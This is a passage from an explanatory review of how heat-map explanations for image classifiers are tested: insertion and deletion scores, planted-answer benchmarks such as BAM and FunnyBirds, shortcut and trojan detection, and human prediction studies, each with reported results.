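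G(S) = s(only S visible) + 1 − s(S removed)

where S is the set of regions chosen so far and s is the class score. The first term is a point on the insertion curve, and s(S removed) is a point on the deletion curve, so the search improves both curves step by step. It needs a great many runs of the network: 10,100 for 100 regions. PhaseWin scores all remaining regions only once per phase, discards or postpones the weak ones, and rechecks a short list of the strongest. This roughly halves the number of runs for image classifiers.

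The search methods win by a wide margin on the two measures they optimise. The paper also reports a measure that they do not optimise, µ-fidelity, in which the experimenter hides random sets of pixels or regions and correlates the fall in the class score with the total importance that the map gave to the hidden part. These are the results for 5,000 correctly classified photographs and CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer trained on images with captions:

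| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | µ-fidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.824 | 0.139 | 0.174 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 0.172 |
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.316 | 0.151 |
| Plain gradient | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.188 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.421 | 0.501 | 0.189 |

The gradient methods come last on insertion and deletion but first on µ-fidelity. Ranking first there doesn't make them more faithful. µ-fidelity correlates amounts, which may put the search methods at a disadvantage because they produce only an order, and on a convolutional version of CLIP, greedy search scored slightly above the plain gradient. Still, the search methods lose their large lead on a measure they did not optimise. Gu and colleagues conclude only that region search is more reliable when insertion and deletion define the target.

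A search over many partial images can find strong support for an answer that the network did not give. For 2,000 images that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified, greedy search looked for regions supporting the network's wrong answer, and its insertion curves peaked at an average score of 0.89. When it looked for regions supporting the correct answer, the curves peaked at 0.74. The network really does produce these scores when given the partial images. The second result may be useful for debugging because it suggests that something else in the photograph misled the network, but it can't explain why the network gave the answer it did.

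Optimising one curve can also make the other worse. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, add a first stage called TRACE, which samples many small sets of regions and moves towards those that produce a high class score on their own. By default, this stage does not account for the effect of removing the regions. On the convolutional CLIP network, starting greedy search from a TRACE set raised insertion from 0.668 to 0.685 but worsened deletion from 0.046 to 0.072. The paper also applies TRACE to models that answer questions about images. Showing these models only the selected regions corrected 94% and 96% of a set of wrong answers. This is useful in practice but is a weak independent check, because the search selects regions that raise the probability of the desired answer.

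AHA, the method from *Learn to Rank*, trains a second network to draw the maps. Its training loss is the deletion area minus the insertion area. Ordinary sorting provides no gradient for training, because a tiny change in a pixel's importance either leaves the order unchanged or makes two pixels swap places abruptly. AHA therefore uses a soft order, in which a region can belong partly to several ranks and the fill covers it partially.

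Schinagl and colleagues warn that ranking individual pixels could teach the second network to produce fine patterns that exploit weaknesses in the network under study. They therefore rank square blocks 8 to 32 pixels wide, shift the grid at random and penalise isolated peaks. These precautions should prevent the crudest of these patterns, such as the speckle in the invented example.

AHA is also evaluated on measures that its training loss does not include, using 5,000 photographs that the network classifies with high confidence. The comparison includes MDA, which optimises the order of patches separately for each photograph, and TIS, which feeds subsets of patches to the transformer but does not optimise the test score directly. Higher scores are better throughout the table.

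| Method | Insertion minus deletion | ROAD | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.555 | 0.471 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.543 | 0.230 |

ROAD is the most informative of these checks because it changes how the removed pixels are filled in. AHA still comes first, which counts in its favour, but its lead over TIS is now only 0.012. MDA loses its advantage and falls behind TIS. MAS is a version of insertion and deletion that also accounts for the sizes of the map's values, so it is too close to the training target to be an independent check.

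Another reply is to compare the maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. On another vision transformer, AHA's maps scored 0.667 for overlap with the outlines, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.702 for MDA and 0.586 for TIS. Schinagl and colleagues take this as confirmation that the maps reflect where objects are and are not an artefact of the training target. They may be right, but overlap with the object measures plausibility, and an accurate map of the wolf classifier would score badly on it.

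One further result raises a doubt about the scores themselves. Schinagl and colleagues trained an AHA network to explain one vision transformer, then used its maps, unchanged, to explain another with smaller patches. On correctly classified photographs, these borrowed maps scored 0.650 for insertion minus deletion, compared with 0.624 for MDA, which was optimised for the transformer being explained. They suggest that accurate networks tend to rely on similar parts of an object, which is plausible. If so, a map can score very well by showing where the object is, without containing much about the particular network. A user checking a network for an unusual flaw needs the network-specific information that the borrowed map lacks. In the paper's one small demonstration with a planted cue, a modified network relied on a white circle. AHA missed the circle at first, but found it after a few extra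 optimisation steps on each image.

A high score from such a method still shows that certain regions, with a certain fill, are enough to produce or destroy the answer. But the score is no longer independent evidence that the map describes how the network processed the intact photograph, because the method would have found a high-scoring order even if the map didn't.

### Networks that label every pixel

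Segmentation networks assign a class to every pixel, for example by marking which pixels belong to a train. A heat map for such a network explains why it labelled a particular region as it did. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, adapted the deletion test to this case. Their benchmark uses three networks and two collections of photographs with labelled outlines. The score s is the average probability of "train" over all the pixels inside the train's outline. They replace the top 20% of the marked pixels inside the outline with the average colour and compute the relative drop:

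drop = (s before − s after) / s before

They then repeat this with the top 20% of the marked pixels outside the outline. They measure leakage, meaning credit the map assigns outside the target region, by dividing the absolute size of the outside drop by that of the inside drop.

A grid method, which hides one square of the image at a time and records how much s falls, had the largest inside drop and the smallest outside drop. This is expected, because the method does almost the same thing as the test. A gradient method, Seg-XRes-CAM, was faster, and its maps changed less under small disturbances of the image. Sakib and colleagues combined the two into a new method, which beat the gradient methods on the inside drop in every run but did not match the grid method. The order changed in the insertion version of the test, where another gradient method, Seg-Grad-CAM, came first with its broad maps.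 Sakib and colleagues therefore advise against ranking methods by insertion alone.

The leakage measure assumes that a network should not need anything outside the target region, but networks often use context, such as the rails below a train. If a map marks the rails and hiding them lowers the "train" score, the map is right that the network relies on them, yet it gets a worse leakage score. For one of the three networks, hiding the outside pixels marked by Seg-XRes-CAM changed s by an average of about 2.6 times its original value. A probability can't fall by more than its full value, so in some photographs hiding those pixels must have made the network much more confident about the target. The pixels strongly influenced the network's answer, but the measure still treats marking them as an error.

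## Does an explanation find the right answer when the experimenter has planted it?

A deletion test shows whether hiding the marked pixels lowers a score, but not what the correct map would have looked like. Experimenters can establish the correct map in advance by building the images, or training the network, so that they know what the output depends on. They did this with the wolf classifier by training it on snowy photographs.

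Designs differ in how much the experimenter knows about the right answer. In the weakest, the experimenter knows only where an object is. In stronger designs, the experimenter also knows how the output changes when a particular part or cue appears or disappears. Researchers can also plant the answer inside a network by building synthetic units with known behaviour.

### Grids of photographs

In a simple design, the experimenter joins several photographs into a grid, such as a two-by-two grid of a husky, a teapot, a bus and a daisy. The experimenter then computes the heat map for "husky", and the score is the share of its positive importance that falls in the husky's cell. A map that spread its importance evenly would score 25%, or about 11% on a three-by-three grid.

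The experimenter knows which cell contains the husky, but the network may not use only that cell. If the bus is in a snowy street and the network associates snow with huskies, a faithful map will mark the street and score lower for it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) point out in *FunnyBirds* that grids, like photographs with parts removed, may also be unlike the network's training images.

### Objects pasted onto scenes

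Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, controlled what the network learns as well as what the image contains. They cut out ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them into photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every pairing has 1,000 images, so the object does not help predict the scene. They then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

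They also checked that the networks had learned as intended. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. When they replaced the scenes with grey, the scene network's accuracy fell to 9.8%. They therefore know that a pasted dog matters more to the object network than to the scene network, but not how much any particular pixel matters.

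Their benchmark, BAM, has three scores. All of them use the average importance of the pixels in the object's region.

- Model contrast is the region's importance for the object network minus its importance for the scene network. It should be large. A method that returned blank maps would correctly ignore the dog in the scene network, but its contrast would be zero.
- Input dependence uses only the scene network. It is the share of images in which the region gets less importance when it shows the pasted object than when it shows the original scene. Random regions score about 50%.
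- Input independence uses a dog-like patch that the experimenters optimise until adding it barely changes the network's outputs. The score is the share of images in which the patch changes the region's importance by less than 10%.

Grad-CAM did well on all three scores. Plain gradients did well on the two input scores but had low contrast between the networks. Most of the other methods gave the dog-like patch much more importance in over 80% of images, even though the patch had almost no effect on the output. Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values are especially likely to make this mistake.

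Yang and Kim also varied how useful the dog was for identifying the scene. In one network's training images, only bamboo forests contained dogs. For other networks, dogs appeared in two to all ten scene classes. Removing the dog from bamboo-forest images lowered accuracy from 97% to 78% for the network that had seen dogs only there, but just from 95% to 93% for the network that had seen dogs in every class. As dogs appeared in more classes, the dog's effect on accuracy shrank, and the importance that Grad-CAM gave it closely followed.

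The results of TCAV, which tests a concept that the user chooses, also changed. TCAV compares a layer's activations for images with and without the concept, finds the direction that separates them, and measures whether moving the activations in that direction would raise the class score. The other methods' results changed much less. The dog's edges were always visible in Guided Backpropagation maps.

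The input-dependence score has a questionable premise. Removing the object made the scene network more confident in most images, so the object did affect the output. There is therefore some reason for a map that shows influence in either direction to mark the object.

### Birds with removable parts

BAM shows which of two networks should give a region more importance, while FunnyBirds estimates how the parts of a single object should rank in importance. Its images are computer drawings of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, out of 2,592 possible ones. The viewpoint, lighting and background objects vary between images. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images.

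The experimenter can draw the same scene again without the beak, so there is no grey patch or blur where the beak was. Hesse and colleagues also removed random parts from half of the training images and, for those images, treated every species that matched the remaining parts as equally correct. An image of a bird without a beak therefore resembles images the network was trained on. Unlike ROAR, FunnyBirds achieves this without replacing the network that the maps explain.

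Suppose that, in a trial with invented numbers, the network's raw score for the correct species is 12.0 when the bird is complete. Removing the beak lowers the score to 8.0, so the beak contributed 4.0. The experimenter puts the beak back and does the same for each other part, then adds up the heat map's importance within each part.

| Part removed | Score without it | Fall in score | Importance in the heat map |
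|---|---|---|---|
| Wings | 7.0 | 5.0 | 0.40 |
| Beak | 8.0 | 4.0 | 0.05 |
| Tail | 9.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Feet | 10.5 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Eyes | 11.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The beak caused the second-largest fall, but the map ranks it last. The test measures the agreement between the two orders with a rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of parts and d is the difference between a part's two ranks. The beak's ranks differ by 3, those of the tail, feet and eyes by 1 each, and those of the wings by 0. The squares add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. Hesse and colleagues average ρ over all test images and rescale it to ½ + ρ/2, so that 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. This map would score 0.7.

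That would be a fairly typical result. The table shows the scores of three methods on three networks.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

A different method scores highest on each network, so a ranking of methods on one network is weak evidence of how they rank on another. None of the 24 combinations of network and method in the study scored above 0.79.

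The methods were better at finding which parts mattered at all. Integrated Gradients scored 0.95 on VGG16 on a combined measure of this, which also penalises maps for marking irrelevant parts. Another test uses two wrong species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird in the image, and checks whether the map for each species favours the parts that species shares with the bird. Integrated Gradients scored 0.98 on ResNet-50, while Grad-CAM scored 0.48 on the vision transformer, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

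Planted parts can also test explanations other than heat maps. The network ProtoPNet bases its explanation on matches between patches of the image and patches from its training images that it scores as similar. Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 of these matches and found that only 510 had a bird part in common, so nearly half paired patches that few people would call similar.

The ranking test assumes that each part contributes separately. Suppose the beak or the tail alone is enough to identify a species. Removing either one hardly changes the network's score, but removing both lowers it sharply, so a map that correctly marks both does badly on the test. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and note that heat maps depend on it too, because they give each part its own importance. They suggest that heat maps may be too crude a summary of the network, which would be another reason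 for the low scores.

### Shortcuts planted in the training data

People often use explanations to look for shortcuts, such as the snow in the wolf photographs. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, a 2020 study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, found that some heat maps could reveal a planted shortcut. But the experimenters knew what to look for, as Adebayo and colleagues pointed out in a 2022 follow-up. A hospital checking a new network usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for.

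The 2022 study used X-rays of hands and knees as well as photographs of dogs. The planted cue was a text tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background, and it appeared in the training images of only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, a hospital tag marked children who had not reached puberty. When a network relied on the cue, adding it to images switched most of the network's answers, so the cue was usually enough to produce the answer. An ideal map that marks only the cue is therefore a reasonable approximation, although the network may also use some of the anatomy.

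They scored heat maps by structural similarity, where 1 means identical. These are the results for the tag in hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network, tagged image: similarity to the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Network that ignores the tag, tagged image: similarity to the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
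| Both networks, untagged image: similarity of their maps to each other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

A user who suspects the tag and has an image containing it will see it marked (top row). Guided Backpropagation does best here, but it also has the most false alarms (middle row). All four methods partly mark the tag even when the network ignores it. Every method did poorly on the blurred background, even when the experimenters looked specifically for the blur.

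The bottom row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user to the problem. The numbers are less clear. By the paper's own rule of thumb, a similarity between 0.2 and 0.4 is weak, so the maps did change for three of the methods. But two separately trained networks can produce different maps even if neither has learned a shortcut, and the user has no sound network to compare with. The maps may still contain evidence that a trained classifier could detect but a person could not, as in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*.

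Other kinds of explanation had the same difficulty. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the experimenters tested for those concepts, with fewer false alarms than the heat maps. But its results for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, didn't reveal that anything was wrong. A method that lists the training images with the most influence on a prediction exposed the tag only if the user happened to ask about a tagged image.

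Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | No warning, sound network | No warning, reliant network | Warning, sound network | Warning, reliant network |
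|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants with both a warning and the TCAV results rejected the reliant network. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its rating from 4 to 3. This suggests a little more caution, but a one-point difference may mean very little, since participants with a warning and no explanation rated the reliant network higher than the sound one. Without a warning, the influential training images lowered the ratings of both networks equally, so they made people more cautious without helping them find the reliant one.

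### Hidden triggers

A user might come across a tagged X-ray by chance, but some planted behaviour never shows up in ordinary test images. A trojan is a response that an attacker has trained into a network. The network behaves normally until an image contains a particular trigger, such as a certain sticker, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Heat maps of ordinary images can't mark the trigger because those images don't contain it.

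Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans of three types and judged explanation tools by how well they helped people discover the triggers. They tested heat maps and nine feature-synthesis tools, two of them their own. Feature-synthesis tools construct an image from scratch that produces a given response, so unlike heat maps, they don't need an example of the trigger. Even without one, they did better than heat maps, although Casper and colleagues still see much room for improvement.

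Testing whether people discover the trigger has an advantage over the tag experiments, because nobody has to define an ideal map or choose a measure of similarity. But it favours triggers that people can recognise and name, and the flaws a network picks up by accident may be harder to describe.

### Scoring maps against object outlines

Many researchers compare heat maps with human-drawn outlines of the object instead of planting an answer. This takes little effort and works on natural images, but it assumes that the network uses the object, which was false for the wolf classifier.

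For example, in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) applied five heat-map methods to 11 networks with between 7 million and 303 million parameters, using photographs of pets and two sets of chest X-rays. They used two scores. If the outline contains k pixels, relevance rank accuracy is the share of the map's k top-ranked pixels that fall inside it. The other score measures whether positive importance falls inside the outline and negative importance outside.

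Of 90 statistical tests of the effect of network size, 48 showed no significant difference. The largest network of its family scored best in 11, and a smaller network matched or beat it in the remaining 31. Most of the differences were very small. Training a network on another large image collection first didn't consistently help either.

On X-rays showing a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the networks classified reasonably well, but rank accuracy was only 0.009 to 0.033. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may have relied on something outside the outlined area. This is possible, but the outlines cover an average of only 1.4% of the image, so a random ranking of the pixels would score about 0.014. A random ranking would score about 0.18 on the COVID X-rays, where the maps scored 0.20 to 0.38, and about 0.30 on the pet photographs, where they scored 0.29 to 0.46. Many of the maps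 were therefore only slightly better than chance.

A score near chance may mean that the map is wrong, or that it is right about a network that uses something else, such as a tube that doctors insert to treat the collapsed lung. Cedro and Chlebus acknowledge that useful medical evidence can also lie outside the outline. Their results support the claim that the maps of larger networks don't overlap better with the outlines, but they can't show whether those maps are more or less faithful. To find out, someone would have to change the outlined region, or add and remove the suspected cue, and see whether the network's answer changes.

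### Do results on artificial images carry over?

Cartoon birds and pasted dogs are much simpler than most photographs, so a method could do well on them and still fail in practice. Yang and Kim accept this about BAM, but they argue that a method that fails such an easy test will probably fail harder ones too.

Hesse and colleagues compare FunnyBirds to a laboratory experiment, which gives up some realism for control. Adding real backgrounds and textured parts hardly changed their results because the networks learned to ignore these details. This is somewhat reassuring about backgrounds, but the birds still have only five clearly separated parts, and objects in photographs vary in ways that are much harder to list. Hesse and colleagues recommend testing on natural images as well.

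The results for two methods fit Yang and Kim's reply, because in this small comparison a failure on BAM carried over to more realistic images but a success did not. Guided Backpropagation did badly on BAM, and in the 2022 shortcut study it also marked ignored tags more than the other three heat-map methods did in all three datasets, two of which consist of real X-rays. Plain gradients looked good on BAM's input scores, but in the dog photographs they strongly marked a tag that the network ignored.

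Even a failure can be specific to the test. Grad-CAM and RISE produce coarse maps, and Hesse and colleagues suggest that this may be why the two methods missed relevant parts in FunnyBirds, where the parts are small. The same methods could work well on photographs in which the important region is large.

The shortcut experiments come closest to practical use because only the cue is artificial. A hospital could plant a tag in its own X-rays, train a copy of its network on them, and check whether its preferred explanation method finds the tag. If the method misses the tag, the hospital has little reason to trust it with a subtler cue. Even a method that finds the tag may miss shortcuts that are harder to see, as the results for blurred backgrounds suggest.

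## Do heat maps help people predict what a network will do?

A heat map that marks a planted tag may still be useless to the person looking at it. Ratings of trust or satisfaction can't show whether the map helps, because people can like an explanation without learning anything from it. A stricter test is to ask people to predict the network's output on new inputs. How well they can do this after seeing an explanation is called simulatability. For example, someone who has understood that the wolf classifier relies on snow should predict that it will call a husky on a ski slope a wolf.

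### How a prediction experiment works

Participants first study photographs with the network's answers, and some also see a heat map for each photograph. The experimenter then shows everyone new photographs without heat maps and asks them to predict the network's answers. A prediction counts as right if it matches the network's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

People can predict a network's answers well without any explanation. If the network is right about 90% of the photographs, a participant who ignores the network and names the animal will score 90%. Experimenters can prevent this by choosing photographs so that the network gets half of them wrong. But participants may also work out the network's rule from the photographs and the network's answers alone, so the experiment needs a second group that studies the same material without heat maps.

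In an invented example, participants predict the wolf classifier's answers for 20 new photographs. Guessing gives 10 correct predictions on average. The group that studied heat maps gets 15 right (75%). The group without maps also beats guessing, with 13 right (65%), because some of its members noticed the snow for themselves. The maps therefore account for only two of the five correct predictions that the first group gained over guessing. Dividing the two accuracies gives 75/65, or about 1.15, where 1 means that the maps made no difference.

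The two groups should consist of different people, since anyone who does the task twice may improve through practice. Varying one kind of information at a time also helps. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) did this with four groups, who saw heat maps, class scores, both or neither.

### Early tests with human readers

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, 50 people used heat maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

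In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) tested heat maps from a convolutional network that distinguishes angry from happy faces. They borrowed their method from psychophysics, which measures perception through many short controlled trials. Each trial showed only the pixels ranked highest in a heat map, starting with 5% of the face and ending with 60%. The 62 participants chose "anger", "happiness" or "I don't know". They needed the fewest pixels to recognise the emotion with Guided Backpropagation, followed by LRP and then the plain gradient. When the network classified the same masked faces, no method was clearly best.

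This experiment measured how well people recognise a face from some of its pixels, and participants did not have to predict the network's answer. Guided Backpropagation tends to mark edges even in untrained networks, and the edges of a mouth are enough to show a smile. Its maps could therefore produce the best results without containing much information about the network. Participants also gave the same wrong answers as the network more often with these maps. Biessmann and Refiano interpret this as a harmful bias towards the algorithm, but these participants chose "I don't know" less often, which gave them more opportunities to be wrong.

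### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran the full prediction experiment on three tasks in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They collected responses from 1,150 people on a crowdsourcing site and analysed those of the 723 who passed their checks, about 30 for each task and condition. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs and then predicted the network's answers for seven new ones. They could still see that round's five photographs during the test, which reduced the role of memory, but the new photographs had no heat maps.

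In the first task, an InceptionV1 network distinguished wolves from huskies by the background. In the second, a network sorted leaves into two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. In the third, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In both animal tasks, the network was wrong about half of the photographs.

The experiment had eight groups. One saw no explanation, and six saw maps from different methods, including occlusion, which hides one patch of the image at a time. The last group saw maps of whatever stands out in the photograph, computed without the network. This control matters because any coloured overlay might make people pay more attention.

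The table gives each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without explanations, which averaged about 62% on wolves, 75% on leaves and 60% on foxes. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

| Map shown during study | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (ignores the network) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
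| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Heat maps helped a lot on the wolf task, where people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted about 82% of the network's answers. The best method depended on the task, and only SmoothGrad helped significantly on two of them. Colin and colleagues suggest that coarse maps suit a large cue such as a snowy background, while the plain gradient suits fine cues such as the veins of a leaf. They also conclude from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the control maps had almost no effect on the leaf task.

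### Why the maps did not help with foxes

None of the six methods improved predictions on the fox photographs. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it showed no sign of the large benefit seen with the wolves.

Colin and colleagues first used the deletion score to test whether the maps were less faithful on the fox task, but found no pattern that could explain the failure. They then tested whether the maps were too complicated, estimating complexity from how well each map compressed as an image file. Complexity did not distinguish the fox task from the others either.

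Their preferred explanation is that heat maps show only which parts of an image a network uses. In the wolf photographs, a marked background gives viewers almost all the information they need, because snow and grass look so different. A map that marks a fox's ears doesn't show whether their width, shape or colour led the network to classify the animal as a kit fox. To test this idea, they cut out the regions that the maps marked in each class and measured how similar the regions looked between classes. The similarity scores were 0.24 to 0.31 for wolves and huskies and 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes, with higher scores meaning more similar.

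Similarity explains the results for the leaves less well. The regions marked by Integrated Gradients scored 0.41 there, as high as any score for the foxes, yet these maps did help people predict the network. Similarity may still matter, but there can't be a simple threshold above which maps stop working. The three tasks also differ in many other ways, and each involves only one pair of classes. In his thesis, Fel, a co-author of the study, considers another possibility, that the networks are partly at fault because they don't reason as people do.

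### Trust in wrong answers

An explanation can do harm if it persuades people to accept a mistake. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) investigated this in *HIVE*, using 19 studies with 50 participants each. They tested Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be easier to interpret: ProtoPNet, BagNet and ProtoTree. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image, and ProtoTree arranges patch comparisons like ProtoPNet's in a decision tree. They tested all four on bird species classification, and Grad-CAM and BagNet on ImageNet as well.

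In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The experimenters hid the names of the classes so that people could not rely on what they knew about birds.

| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
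| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions in every study. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that explanations create trust even when the network is wrong. But there was no comparison group with a meaningless explanation or no explanation, so some of this trust may be a general tendency to say yes. The experimenters left such a group out because, without class names, its members would have had no relevant information. That is a good reason for leaving it out when measuring how much people learn, but the group would have shown how often people say yes by default.

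In another task, participants saw four heat maps of the same photograph, one for each of four classes, and tried to pick the class the network had chosen. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM on birds, participants were right 69.2% of the time when the network's answer was correct and 53.6% when it was wrong. With BagNet, the figures were 50.4% and 30.0%.

The BagNet result is striking because BagNet is designed to choose the class whose map has the highest total, so participants only had to find the map with the strongest colours. An explanation can therefore be completely faithful and still fail because people can't read it. Participants could see the maps when they answered, so their scores measure how well people read a map, not whether they learned a rule they could apply to new photographs.

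People valued the explanations anyway. On average, they said they would switch to a network without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE misrepresents the networks that compare patches. HIVE's questionnaires hide the similarity scores the networks use and ask people to judge each comparison as if it could be understood on its own. This objection weakens the results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree but doesn't affect those for heat maps.

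### Heat maps against similar photographs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay participants to decide whether a ResNet-34's answers about photographs were correct. Participants saw each photograph with the network's answer and confidence score. One group saw no explanation, while the others also saw either a heat map or the three most similar training photographs from the class the network had named. One type of heat map came from a detector that marks the main object in any photograph without using the ResNet-34.

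Half of the participants worked on ImageNet photographs and half on dog breeds. A third of the images were adversarial, meaning the experimenters had changed them very slightly to fool the network. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

| Shown with the answer and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation (finds the regions that most raise confidence) | 73.9 | 56.7 |
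| Object detector's map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, similar photographs helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM or the object detector's map, because viewers can compare the photographs with the image. When the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the three lorikeets in the similar photographs had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. The heat map only marked the bird. In a follow-up with 11 researchers, those with similar photographs scored 76.7% and those with Grad-CAM scored 68.0%, but groups of six and five are too small to give strong evidence.

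On dog breeds, people shown either Extremal Perturbation maps or similar photographs were significantly worse at judging the network's answers than people shown no explanation. The network misclassified two-thirds of the images in the pool, so a participant who rejected every answer would have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on dogs. Nguyen and colleagues report that people with explanations generally accepted the network's answers more often than people without them. This comparison, which HIVE lacked, supports HIVE's conclusion about misplaced trust. People shown the object detector's map were the exception and rejected more answers.

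The results improve when the experimenters leave out the adversarial images and weight the rest by how common they are in the full dataset. On ImageNet, the network alone, accepting its own answers above a fixed confidence, was right in 80.8% of cases. People who saw only its answer and confidence were right in 84.8%, and people with heat maps scored roughly 6 to 8 points higher than the network alone. But the object detector's map also produced a gain in this range, so most of the gain can't come from information about how the network reached its answer. On ordinary dog photographs, only people who saw similar training photographs did better than the network alone (82.9% against 81.1%).

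Judging whether the network's answer is correct differs from predicting that answer, because a person who recognises the bird in the image can judge the answer without understanding the network.

### Does a more accurate map help more?

Two studies suggest that automatic scores cannot replace these experiments. Nguyen and colleagues compared their participants' accuracy with three scores for how well a map overlaps with a box drawn around the object. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and close to zero in all other cases. Overlap with the object measures plausibility, so these correlations provide little evidence about faithfulness. Colin and colleagues tested three faithfulness scores (deletion, insertion and µ-fidelity), and none of them predicted which maps helped people. The relation with deletion was, if anything, slightly negative.

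Faithfulness may still matter to users. The methods in these studies also differ in how noisy, coarse and complicated their maps look, and any of these differences could hide the benefit of a more faithful map.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated accuracy from appearance by using curves instead of photographs. Each random curve contained one peak or valley that determined a simulated AI's answer. A heat map marked this feature, and the experimenters shifted the map to cover 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the relevant stretch. The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more. The maps stayed visible during the predictions, but they couldn't reveal the answer because peaks and valleys were equally likely to appear anywhere.

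Participants' average accuracy was 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5%, from the most faithful maps to the least. The difference between the first two groups was inconclusive, but the 70% and 55% groups did clearly worse than the group with perfect maps and barely better than guessing. Faithfulness therefore mattered, although slightly improving a poor map didn't help. Even with perfect maps, some participants stayed near 50%, and only 14 of 51 could name the pattern the AI used. Photographs offer more context than random curves, so heat maps of photographs may become useless at a different level of faithfulness.

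### What the predictions can miss

People may predict a network's answers correctly for the wrong reason. Some participants in the curve experiment made accurate predictions but described the wrong pattern afterwards. The same could happen with photographs. Suppose a network relies on snow, but a faulty heat map marks the pine trees behind it. If snow and pines always occur together in the test photographs, people who learn to look for pines will predict every answer correctly.

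An unfaithful explanation can also reveal the network's answer. Colin and colleagues removed the maps before the test because a map that merely encoded that answer would otherwise earn a perfect score. Removing them also means the test misses any benefit that people get only while looking at a map, and a doctor would normally have the map in view.

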